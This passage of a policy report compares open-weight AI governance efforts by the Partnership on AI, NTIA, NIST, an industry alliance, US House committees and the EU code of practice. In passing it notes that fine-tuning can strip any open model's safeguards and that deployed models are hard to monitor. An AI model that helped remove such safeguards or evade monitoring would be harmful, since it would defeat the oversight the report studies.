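| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Developers |
| Prevent | Mark models with digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Developers |
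| Detect | Monitor misuse and user feedback | Developers, application builders |
| Detect | Set up channels for reporting incidents | Developers, hosting platforms, application builders |
| Respond | Penalise users who break the rules | Hosting platforms, application builders |
| Respond | Plan for incidents and for retiring models | Developers, hosting platforms |
| Respond | Publish transparency reports | Developers, hosting platforms, application builders |

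Developers still have primary responsibility for 12 of the 15 measures, and they share that responsibility with no other group for seven of them. Application builders have primary responsibility for six measures and hosting platforms for five. Adapters, the people and companies who fine-tune models for new purposes, have it for only one, though they have a supporting role in seven others. The Partnership expected adapters to need closer attention from policymakers as the group matures.

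Dividing the work makes most sense for harms that involve many parties. The Partnership's example is sexual images made without the subject's consent. Developers can screen their training data, those who adapt models can add content filters, and hosting platforms can act against models tailored to produce such images. Application builders can let people report the images, and social media companies can limit their spread.

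The report acknowledges that its measures, such as moderation by hosting platforms, are hard to carry out. A platform would give people a structured way to report abusive models, check each model's documentation and apply the same rules to everyone. For some models, it could also review the documentation before allowing an upload. The Partnership concedes that such reviews would be difficult for models that change often or that people develop in public from the start. The reviews could also turn a platform from a neutral host into a publisher. Penalties depend on user accounts, so they affect people who upload models more than people who download them.

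Monitoring is similarly weak once people run a downloaded copy on their own machines, because the developer can only read public forums and collect complaints, which are unlikely to reveal a careful criminal.

Plans for retiring a model are weaker still. The Partnership advises developers and platforms to decide in advance when they would stop hosting a model or change its licence to limit further use. But it acknowledges that neither step shuts down systems that others have built with the weights. It has similar doubts about enforcing responsible AI licences, which forbid harmful uses.

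Platforms and application builders can therefore do most where they still control a server or an account. Everyone else has the best opportunity to act before a model is released. The Partnership pointed to a gap in its own work on that stage, because in July 2024 nobody had yet set out what level of risk should count against releasing a model openly.

### Frontier models with open weights

For frontier models with open weights, the website has brief advice instead of guidelines. Developers should start with staged release and restricted access until they have established confidence in their risk management. Open access "may become viable if adequate safeguards are demonstrated". The November 2024 checklists also omit open-weight frontier models. Two of them cover frontier models, one for restricted access and one for models that a company builds into its own products without releasing them.

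Caution is sensible because released weights cannot be recalled. But the Partnership recommends a temporary limit on release without defining adequate safeguards, specifying who would judge them or suggesting how long the restricted stage should last. It also warns that weights can leak during that stage. It provides 19 guidelines for developers of weaker open models, but no list of minimum tests for a developer who ignores the advice to limit release.

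The definition of "frontier" is therefore very important. The website asks four questions, and a yes to any one of them is enough. Partnership on AI uses a looser rule in its checklist for frontier models with restricted access, where a model could count as frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the end of 2026, shows how hard the questions are to answer:

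1. **Is it significantly more capable than the current state of the art?** If the state of the art includes closed models, the answer is no, because Kimi trailed them when its weights came out. Among large open-weight models it ranks first, but narrowly. The Partnership does not specify which comparison to use or how large a lead would be significant.
2. **Do its parameters or computing resources greatly exceed current standards?** The Partnership gives no figure for current standards, so two developers with identical models could answer differently.
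3. **Does it show self-learning capabilities beyond those of current AI?** The guidance contains no definition of self-learning and no test for it.
4. **Does the developer let it execute commands or act in the real world through released interfaces or applications?** In AISI's tests the model attacked simulated networks, so it can certainly execute commands. The question, however, is about what Moonshot's own products allow. Anyone with the weights can connect the model to a command line without Moonshot's help.

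The fourth question seems the most likely to be answered yes. If it is, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a frontier model, and Moonshot should have begun with staged or restricted access. If all four answers are no, the model belongs to the middle type, and Moonshot could publish the weights after working through the 19 guidelines. The Partnership says to choose the more capable type when in doubt, which favours the stricter result. Still, the choice between publishing now and holding back depends on terms that the Partnership left undefined.

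The fourth question has also become too broad. Acting through software tools was unusual in 2023, but leading models now routinely work as agents, so the question would also put many far weaker models in the frontier group. The first question is too narrow because its baseline moves as closed models improve. An open model that trails the closed frontier by a few months will never count as frontier under that test, even if it can do things that no model could do when the Partnership wrote the question.

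The website's examples are of little help. In July 2026 it still listed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as an example of the middle type, along with Claude, Llama and Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024. Its only example of a frontier model was "extremely large multimodal models", which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

### Who took part and who follows the guidance

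More than 40 institutions contributed to the 2023 draft. The working group had 15 named members. Eight came from Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and IBM. Five came from research and policy organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two were the Partnership's own staff. None came from Hugging Face or a Chinese developer. The Partnership cautions readers not to take the guidance as the view of any contributor or organisation, so joining the group did not commit a company to anything.

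The value-chain report involved a wider range of people. The 28 people thanked by name include staff from Mozilla, EleutherAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and Thorn, which works on child safety. Four came from GitHub, but none came from Hugging Face or Civitai, although hosting platforms have primary responsibility for a third of the measures. The list may be incomplete, but it is still a concern that the platforms with the most to do may have had little say in what was asked of them.

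The website carries ten statements of support for the guidance, including some from people at Meta, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Intel. All ten speakers had a role in the Partnership, on its board, its steering committee or the working group. They praise the guidance and the way the Partnership produced it, but none promises that their organisation will follow it. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* similarly describes the July 2024 report as an important step and recommends it to policymakers, without committing GitHub to its measures.

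### What the progress reports found

In February 2025 the Partnership published its own review of what companies disclose about their models after release, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* by Pratt and Tanjaya. The review covered 12 developers, seven with open models and five with restricted ones. Six of the 12 had staff in the working group that helped write the guidance.

They examined four practices: sharing information on how people use a model, supporting research into its effects on society, reporting incidents and rule-breaking, and sharing user feedback. They divided these into 18 activities and rated how many of the 12 developers carried out each one as of November 2024. A "low" rating generally meant one to three developers, "medium" four to six, and "high" seven or more. They did not rate one activity because it did not depend mainly on developers.

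| Adoption | Number of activities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Systematically reporting incidents to a third party; tracking watermarks or other identifiers |
| Low | 8 | Publishing usage statistics; sharing summaries of incidents |
| Medium | 4 | Monitoring for incidents; disclosing researchers' access |
| High | 2 | Explaining how users can give feedback; announcing funds or staff for research on social effects |

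Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as collecting feedback to train better models. Companies often gathered information about misuse but published little of it. For open models, there was little adoption of the post-release measures proposed in the July 2024 report, such as incident and transparency reporting.

Part of the explanation is that developers of open models cannot collect logs from other people's machines. But Pratt and Tanjaya also describe "finger-pointing", in which each party can treat reporting as someone else's job because nobody has agreed who is responsible. The July report was meant to settle that question, though it had been public for only four months when they made this assessment. They also blame missing standards, barriers to sharing data, a lack of common databases and commercial reasons for secrecy.

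The review is useful evidence about disclosure, but it covers only models from the United States and Europe, and its ratings do not account for how well a company carries out a practice. It also has no measurement from before October 2023, so it cannot show whether the guidance changed anyone's behaviour.

Evidence from outside the Partnership is also discouraging. The Partnership asks for tests against deliberate retraining even for models in its middle group, but Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight developer that had reported any. Some developers may run these tests privately, but the guidance also asks them to publish their methods and results.

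Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) updated the review, this time covering 13 developers. Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among them, but not Moonshot. The companies that led on sharing usage information had made significant progress. On reporting incidents and rule-breaking, the leaders had made moderate progress and the rest limited progress. The public still did not know how common harms or serious incidents were. The Partnership found that existing scientific and policy guidance on reporting was hard to implement for open models, which reduced how much developers reported.

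*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a separate annual index, reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies were especially secretive about how people used their main models and with what effects, which agrees with the Partnership's findings. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five developers of open-weight models scored higher overall than the eight developers of closed models. But Meta, which had an employee in the Partnership's working group, was in the bottom half, as were Alibaba and DeepSeek.

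None of these studies measures whether the guidance reduced harm, and this can't be measured without figures on how often harm occurs. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) notes that a report from the standards agency NIST cited the first progress report, which is some evidence of influence on policy.

### Revisions since November 2024

The Partnership appears to have stopped revising the guidance after the three checklists. In August 2026, the newest entry on its dated list of publications on the subject was still the post of 26 November 2024 that announced them. In that post, the Partnership named AI agents as the next focus. The reports it published between September 2025 and May 2026 cover agents, outside assurance of AI systems, corporate risk assessment and transparency, and none is a new edition of the guidance.

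In 2023 the Partnership promised regular updates to its categories of models and releases, and a group to study the guidance in practice through yearly case examples or published analysis. The two progress reports partly fulfil the second promise, but they track what companies disclose, not how the guidelines were applied to particular releases. The categories most need revision, because a developer's answers to the four frontier questions determine whether the Partnership advises against immediate open release. The Partnership set no date for reviewing the categories and named no event that would prompt a review, such as an open model matching a recent closed one in a test of cyberattack skills.

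## The United States: consultation and monitoring in place of restrictions

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold for the largest training runs but left open what to do about public weights. It directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, did this work. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, watch for specific signs of danger and be ready to act on them. This approach was close to the case for revisable standards, but only the government would revise the policy.

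### The consultation and its finding

NTIA (2024) published its request for comment in February 2024. It received 332 responses from companies such as Google and Intel, platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and groups such as the Partnership on AI and the Future of Life Institute. It also held two public events. Outsiders supplied evidence and arguments, but NTIA staff wrote the report.

The executive order defined the models in question, "dual-use foundation models", as those that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. NTIA had to use this definition but pointed out its weaknesses. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after the order, was too small to meet the definition, yet it beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.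 People were also using models well below the size threshold to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent.

NTIA compared three policies: restricting open weights, promoting openness, and continuously monitoring risks. Restrictions could make it harder for criminals and rival states to build on American models. But they would hinder safety research and might push developers to more permissive countries. They would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing capable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code. Promoting openness would put the least burden on developers, but the government would learn little about emerging risks. NTIA chose monitoring, while admitting that it would be expensive and, if done badly, would do little to reduce risk.

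NTIA concluded that the evidence in July 2024 did not show that restrictions were warranted, but did not rule out that they could be in the future. It based this conclusion on an assessment of marginal risk. New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed this approach on behalf of the think tank's Open Technology Institute, which had urged NTIA to focus on marginal risk.

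NTIA argued against an immediate ban partly because a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge whether it was justified. This is true, but much of that evidence would come from releases that nobody can undo. NTIA conceded that proof of a risk might appear only after someone had built or released a model that posed it. Its solution was to study closed models first, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later.

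### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

The government would first collect evidence. NTIA wanted it to encourage audits and disclosures, or compel them where it had the authority, and to support research inside and outside government. Officials would also keep a file on each risk, including unlikely ones, with one or more indicators to watch, a threshold for each, and possible responses if the indicators reached their thresholds.

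| Kind of indicator | NTIA's examples |
|---|---|
| Technical | Ability to handle several kinds of data; an AI agent's ability to affect its surroundings; rates of invented facts or racial bias |
| Societal | How widely people have adopted a system; availability of physical materials that could be dangerous in combination with AI |
| Leading, meaning signs of what open models will soon be able to do | Abilities of the best closed models; how fast open models are catching up on complex tasks |

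NTIA listed ten further factors for deciding which models to watch: parameter count, training compute, training data, architecture and training methods, range of tasks, known harmful uses, number of users, abilities that nobody trained for, measured performance, and the types of information a model can process.

Officials would then evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds and measuring what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and in an open one. Restrictions work best during this period, before the ability is openly available.

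If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government would consider acting. NTIA described several ways of restricting access:

- banning any public distribution of a model, including access through its developer's servers;
- banning publication of the weights while allowing people to use the model through a server;
- requiring a licence before release;
- letting only approved people have the weights, or widening access in stages;
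- making hosting platforms remove restricted weights.

NTIA also listed measures that do not restrict model weights, such as controls on physical materials, better filters for fraudulent email, limits on access to dangerous datasets and help for victims. It expected these to be the most effective response in many cases.

### A worked example

An appendix applies the method to the risk that AI will help more people in the United States make a weapon. Evaluators would determine how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. They would then look up the possible responses in a grid. "Models" below means restricting certain open weights and access to certain closed models. "Fine-tuning" means tighter controls on customers who retrain closed models with sensitive data.

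| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
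| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

If tests show that someone with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal limits, the responsible agency should consider restricting either the models or the materials. Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells and the only option in two of them, presumably because the law already controls the materials tightly.

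NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left specialists to design the real ones. It is still the clearest part of the report, because it commits officials, before the evidence arrives, to considering a particular response. However, its columns don't separate people who could make the weapon only with a model's help from those who could make it without one. If people with master's degrees could already make it using textbooks, officials using the grid would still consider restricting models. NTIA did ask experts to consider how much help the model adds, but the grid has no place to record their answer.

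### Missing thresholds and a short runway

NTIA did not set a threshold for any risk. It did not say how far risks must exceed benefits to "substantially" exceed them, which agency would run the cycle, or when the first review would take place. It mentioned export-control law as one possible basis for restrictions but did not examine the government's legal powers in detail. It warned that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The report was advice to the president and did not bind agencies or developers.

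These gaps are serious because open models can soon catch up with closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyberattack skills in July 2026. NTIA took just over five months to get from its request for comment to a final report, which made only general recommendations. A government that waited for a closed model to show a dangerous ability before choosing a threshold, an agency and a legal power would probably finish after an open model had caught up. The cycle could work only if officials settled all three in advance.

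### Two earlier NTIA processes

NTIA had used a more collaborative method several times since 2012, bringing companies and their critics together to write voluntary rules or guidance on subjects such as mobile apps and drones. The results varied widely, as its processes on facial recognition and software components show.

In February 2014 NTIA convened companies, trade associations and privacy advocates to write a code of conduct for the commercial use of facial recognition. In June 2015 nine advocacy organisations walked out, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). Industry participants would not agree even that companies should obtain consent before using the technology to identify a stranger in public. The advocates' only leverage was their participation, but the process could produce a document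 without them, and in June 2016 the remaining participants, mostly from industry, published recommendations. These encouraged companies to disclose their practices but did not require consent before identifying someone.

The process on software component transparency began in July 2018. Most programs contain components written by others, and buyers often don't know which, so when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital may not know whether its equipment is affected. Software companies, security specialists, medical device makers and hospitals worked out a standard for the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. Device makers and hospitals tried exchanging these lists while the standard was being drafted, so the drafters could learn what worked.

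In May 2021 President Biden made the lists part of federal policy on buying software and told NTIA to define their minimum contents, which it did that July. The work later moved to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which published a draft update for comment in August 2025.

The software process had an easier question to settle, because participants could agree on which facts to list even if they disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. In the facial recognition talks, the main dispute was whether companies would give up a profitable use of the technology. Buyers who wanted the information also took part in the software process, and the government later used its purchasing power to spread the result. Privacy advocates in the facial recognition talks had no comparable support.

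Open weights raise both kinds of question. A standard record of which model a product contains, who built it and how others have altered it would be much like a software bill of materials. Negotiating a rule on when developers must withhold weights would be more like the facial recognition dispute, because some participants would have to give up something they want. In 2024, NTIA consulted others and then wrote its report alone, which avoided the risk of a walk-out but also meant that no company had agreed to anything.

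### NIST's two drafts on misuse

The same executive order led the standards agency NIST to write guidance for developers. NIST's US AI Safety Institute published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024. The guidance was voluntary and had seven objectives for developers: anticipate misuse, plan how to manage it, protect their models from theft, measure the risk, deploy a model only once the risk is under control, respond to misuse after deployment, and be open about all of this.

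A developer of open weights can do most of this before release but can do little to respond to misuse afterward. Commenters also objected that the draft addressed only developers. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, argued that responsibility for open models extends to those who deploy and use them. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked NIST to tailor the guidance separately to open and closed models and to include a way to report incidents after deployment. The AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, opened its detailed response by citing a favourable Federal Trade Commission statement on open weights.

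NIST published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025. It kept developers as the main audience but added advice for others in the supply chain and two appendices that apply the guidelines to particular kinds of misuse. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the wider advice and more detailed timelines, and the AI Alliance reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The commenters had some influence, and the main change matches the one the Partnership on AI made after its own first draft.

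NIST invited comments on the new draft until 15 March 2025, and CDT (2025) submitted comments a decade after leaving the facial recognition talks. A group's withdrawal has less effect on a consultation than on such talks, because the agency can publish its text whether or not the group approves.

The draft lost its legal basis five days after publication, while the comment period was still open. NIST had written it to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January. NIST appears never to have issued a final version. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the project as still active in August 2025, but this is weak evidence of progress. NIST staff did later use the draft's list of supply-chain actors to classify participants at a workshop in May 2025.

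### What NIST found about monitoring

That workshop was one of three that informed *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The workshops drew 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. The publication sorts the participants' remarks and passages from 87 papers by subject and type of problem. It is a survey of expert opinion and contains no measurements of its own or instructions for developers.

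Open-weight models came up mainly as an obstacle. One participant called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". According to the papers, there may be no central party that can observe how people use an open model, and reviewing its later uses takes continuing resources. Participants also noted that people can fine-tune models to produce sexual images of children and that many organisations do not look for such breaches of their terms.

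The NIST publication by Rao and colleagues offers little independent confirmation of the Partnership on AI's earlier findings, because the two documents agree partly as a result of NIST drawing on the Partnership's work. Its literature search began with five papers, including Pratt and Tanjaya's 2025 review for the Partnership, and Pratt reviewed a draft of the NIST publication.

The publication is also narrower than NTIA's plan. It covers the monitoring of individual AI systems but not the spread of models, economic trends or society-wide indicators. NTIA had wanted the government to track some of these, including how widely people adopt a model. The question of who should do the monitoring remained open, and NIST (2026) invited more comments when it released the document in March.

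### The cycle after Executive Order 14110

The revocation removed the order that had put NTIA's recommendations on the government's agenda. It did not formally cancel the recommendations, which had never been binding, but no agency appears to have created the risk files, thresholds and responses that NTIA described.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, went further than NTIA in favour of openness. It encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It also gave NTIA the new job of bringing interested parties together to promote the use of open models by small and medium-sized businesses. The plan was closest to promoting openness, one of the three policies NTIA had compared in 2024.

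Part of the monitoring continued at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department formed from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and kept within NIST. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and examine foreign models for security weaknesses and political influence. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison that found DeepSeek's models less capable than American ones and more vulnerable to attackers who try to take control of an AI agent.

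This work fits NTIA's first step and some of its second, since testers can compare open models with closed ones and estimate how far the open ones lag behind. However, CAISI's results are not tied to thresholds that would require anyone to consider a response. A bad result can influence buyers and politicians, but officials can ignore it without breaking any commitment.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

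In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents.

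The Alliance had 35 members at its launch, according to StorageReview, and more than 120 by October, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Members include Amazon, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and EleutherAI, but none of the Chinese developers at the top of the open-weight ranking. OpenUK, a British open-technology group, objected to the Alliance's narrow geography, and its chief executive, Amanda Brock, called for a "more global and geographically-inclusive approach" (Lwin, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Hugging Face join 30 others*).

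Members mainly contribute software. Nvidia released a framework that makes agents easier to test and audit, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supports a system for verifying an agent's identity. Hugging Face supplied a file format for storing weights that prevents hidden code from running when someone loads a model. Like content filters, these tools protect the organisations that use them but do not restrain attackers.

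In its founding statement, the Alliance also asks policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions. It supports "rigorous evaluation" and clear rules against misuse, but the statement contains no test that a developer must pass and no level of danger at which a member should withhold weights. The Alliance therefore offers less of a standard for release than the Partnership on AI's checklists do.

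Its best argument comes from an intrusion at Hugging Face. Closed AI tools blocked some of the company's forensic work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion. This is one case, and Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run open models, has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But the case illustrates the defensive benefit that NTIA wanted the government to weigh against the risks. GLM-5.2 is also a Chinese model, so the example conflicts with the next development in Washington.

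### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China, chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar respectively, began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, draws on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with officials, industry representatives and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees asked whether American open models gave companies an adequate alternative.

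The chairs found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed models. They also found that much of this use was hard to trace. A company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product that another company buys. NTIA had named adoption as an indicator two years earlier. If the government had tracked adoption since then, Congress might not have needed to request documents from three companies to get a partial picture.

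The report also shows how quickly open-weight models can catch up with closed ones. In April 2026, an American developer considered its closed model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In September, according to the chairs, an American developer found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. NIST rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date. The chairs conclude that Chinese models no longer trail safely by six months in cybersecurity. The five-month lag is within the range the British institute had already estimated, so the finding reflects a dangerous ability arriving when expected more than a sudden acceleration.

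Under NTIA's plan, Mythos Preview would have been a leading indicator, giving officials about five months to respond. They could have used the time to strengthen likely targets, one of the alternatives to restricting weights that NTIA had listed. But they could not have stopped Zhipu from publishing its weights, because the company is outside their jurisdiction and was already on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

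The chairs also cite evidence of actual harm. In late September and early October, several South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, the breaches are stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the targets were real. To establish the marginal risk, though, investigators would need to know whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model or older tools.

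*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The ban would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and the risk of hidden flaws in important systems, but criminals could still download the weights.

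The ban would also depend on a model's country of origin, which is easier to check than its capability but a poor guide to misuse. An American model with the same abilities would be just as useful to an attacker, and the chairs want the United States to produce more competitive open models. Congress was already working toward that goal. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes legislation from September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

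The chairs also propose an "AI bill of materials", which reuses the idea from NTIA's process on software components. It would help a buyer find out, for example, that a customer-service product contains an altered DeepSeek model. The government could again spread the practice through its purchasing rules. But a supplier may not know a model's full history if an earlier party renamed it, so the list's reliability would depend on the records behind it. Methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights could provide a check on those records.

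## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union passed a law first and then had outsiders work out how to comply with it. The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market under their own name. Many of these duties are broad. For example, the provider of a model that poses systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, but the Act doesn't describe the tests or safeguards in detail. As Lacourt explains in a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Article 56 therefore gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, the job of encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. The first code for general-purpose models came out on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers have to meet the legal duties either way.

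### Who wrote the code

The AI Office called for participants in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance for models that pose systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the international safety report, led the group on technical safeguards. The European Commission (2024) reports that a public consultation drew almost 430 submissions before the opening meeting.

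About 1,000 stakeholders then took part in the drafting rounds, by the European Commission's count, which includes representatives of member states and outside observers. They included model developers, small businesses, academics, AI safety specialists, copyright holders and civil society groups. They could speak in meetings, answer polls and comment in writing, but the chairs wrote every draft and nobody voted on the text. The process falls between NTIA's consultation, after which officials wrote the report, and an ISO committee, whose members vote. The finished code reflects the chairs' judgment of what they heard, so being listed as a participant is not evidence that someone agreed with it.

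The drafting was also fast. The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, and the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* invited written comments until noon on 28 November. A two-week deadline is much harder to meet for a volunteer project that maintains an open model than for a company with a policy department.

In each drafting round, the AI Office also invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The first workshop followed Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, argued in 2025 that these workshops gave the largest AI companies privileged access.

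The European Commission gave its reasons for developers' extra access when it announced the process. Developers were the "main addressees" of the code, and the AI Office would share minutes of the workshops with every participant. Both points are reasonable, since a rule about testing models will be poor if nobody consults the people who test them. But the Commission promised only "high-level" minutes, which would not let a civil society group answer a developer's argument in detail. The extra access is well documented, but its effect on the text is much harder to establish because the drafts do not record who asked for each change.

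### What changed between the drafts

The second draft followed in December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The final text was due in May and arrived about ten weeks late.

The drafting process had little room to change the provision that matters most to small open-source developers. Article 53(2) of the Act already exempted free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they posed systemic risk, and a voluntary code could not override that exemption. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* therefore left these exempt models out of its transparency commitments but applied the copyright commitments to everyone. The final text kept this arrangement, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes.

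The drafters had more freedom over how anyone would check compliance. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) attached sample performance indicators, some of them numerical, to its measures and described the indicators as preliminary. The chairs dropped them from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Shared indicators could have let outsiders compare, for example, how thoroughly two developers had tested their models against retraining. Without them, each developer can choose its methods more freely, and a regulator has more trouble judging whether those methods are good or merely convenient.

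### The open-source exemption and its loss

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The exemption for open models is in the Act itself. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies for the exemption if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it without monetisation, and if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. A licence that restricts use can therefore disqualify a model that people commonly call open source.

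| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | The same model if it poses systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
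| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Not required | Required |

The duties in the last column normally apply once training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end then. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

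Designation matters a great deal for open-weight models. As the earlier calculation for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed, a strong model that activates only a few of its parameters at a time could stay well below the threshold. Unless the Commission designates it, such a model could qualify for the exemption however well it performs on a test of hacking skills, and its provider could have to supply little more than a copyright policy and a summary of its training content.

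Developers based outside Europe can also have these duties. The Commission counts a download as one way of placing a model on the market, so a Chinese developer whose weights Europeans can download may be a provider under the Act.

### What the safety chapter requires of an open-weight developer

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is only for those with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out its central process in four steps:

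1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could create.
2. Analyse each one, using model evaluations and other evidence.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

A developer must complete the full process before putting the model on the market. The developer must then keep assessing the model throughout its life, watch how people use it and take account of serious incidents.

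For a closed model, the later duties can help the developer catch risks that the first assessment missed. They help much less with open weights, which the developer cannot monitor properly or recall, so managing the risks depends almost entirely on the assessment before release.

The chapter takes some account of open release. It requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the developer releases the model, and the drafters list fine-tuning among the attacks to consider. Their examples of safeguards include filtering training data and keeping the weights private at first while widening access in stages. The duty to protect weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them, because anyone can then download them.

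The requirement about fine-tuning is demanding if taken seriously. Casper and colleagues found that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any open model. A developer would therefore have to show either that the model is acceptable without its safeguards or that removing them takes enough resources to deter the attackers it is worried about. The second claim is hard to support with current methods, so a strict reading could keep some very capable models closed, although the code does not ban open release.

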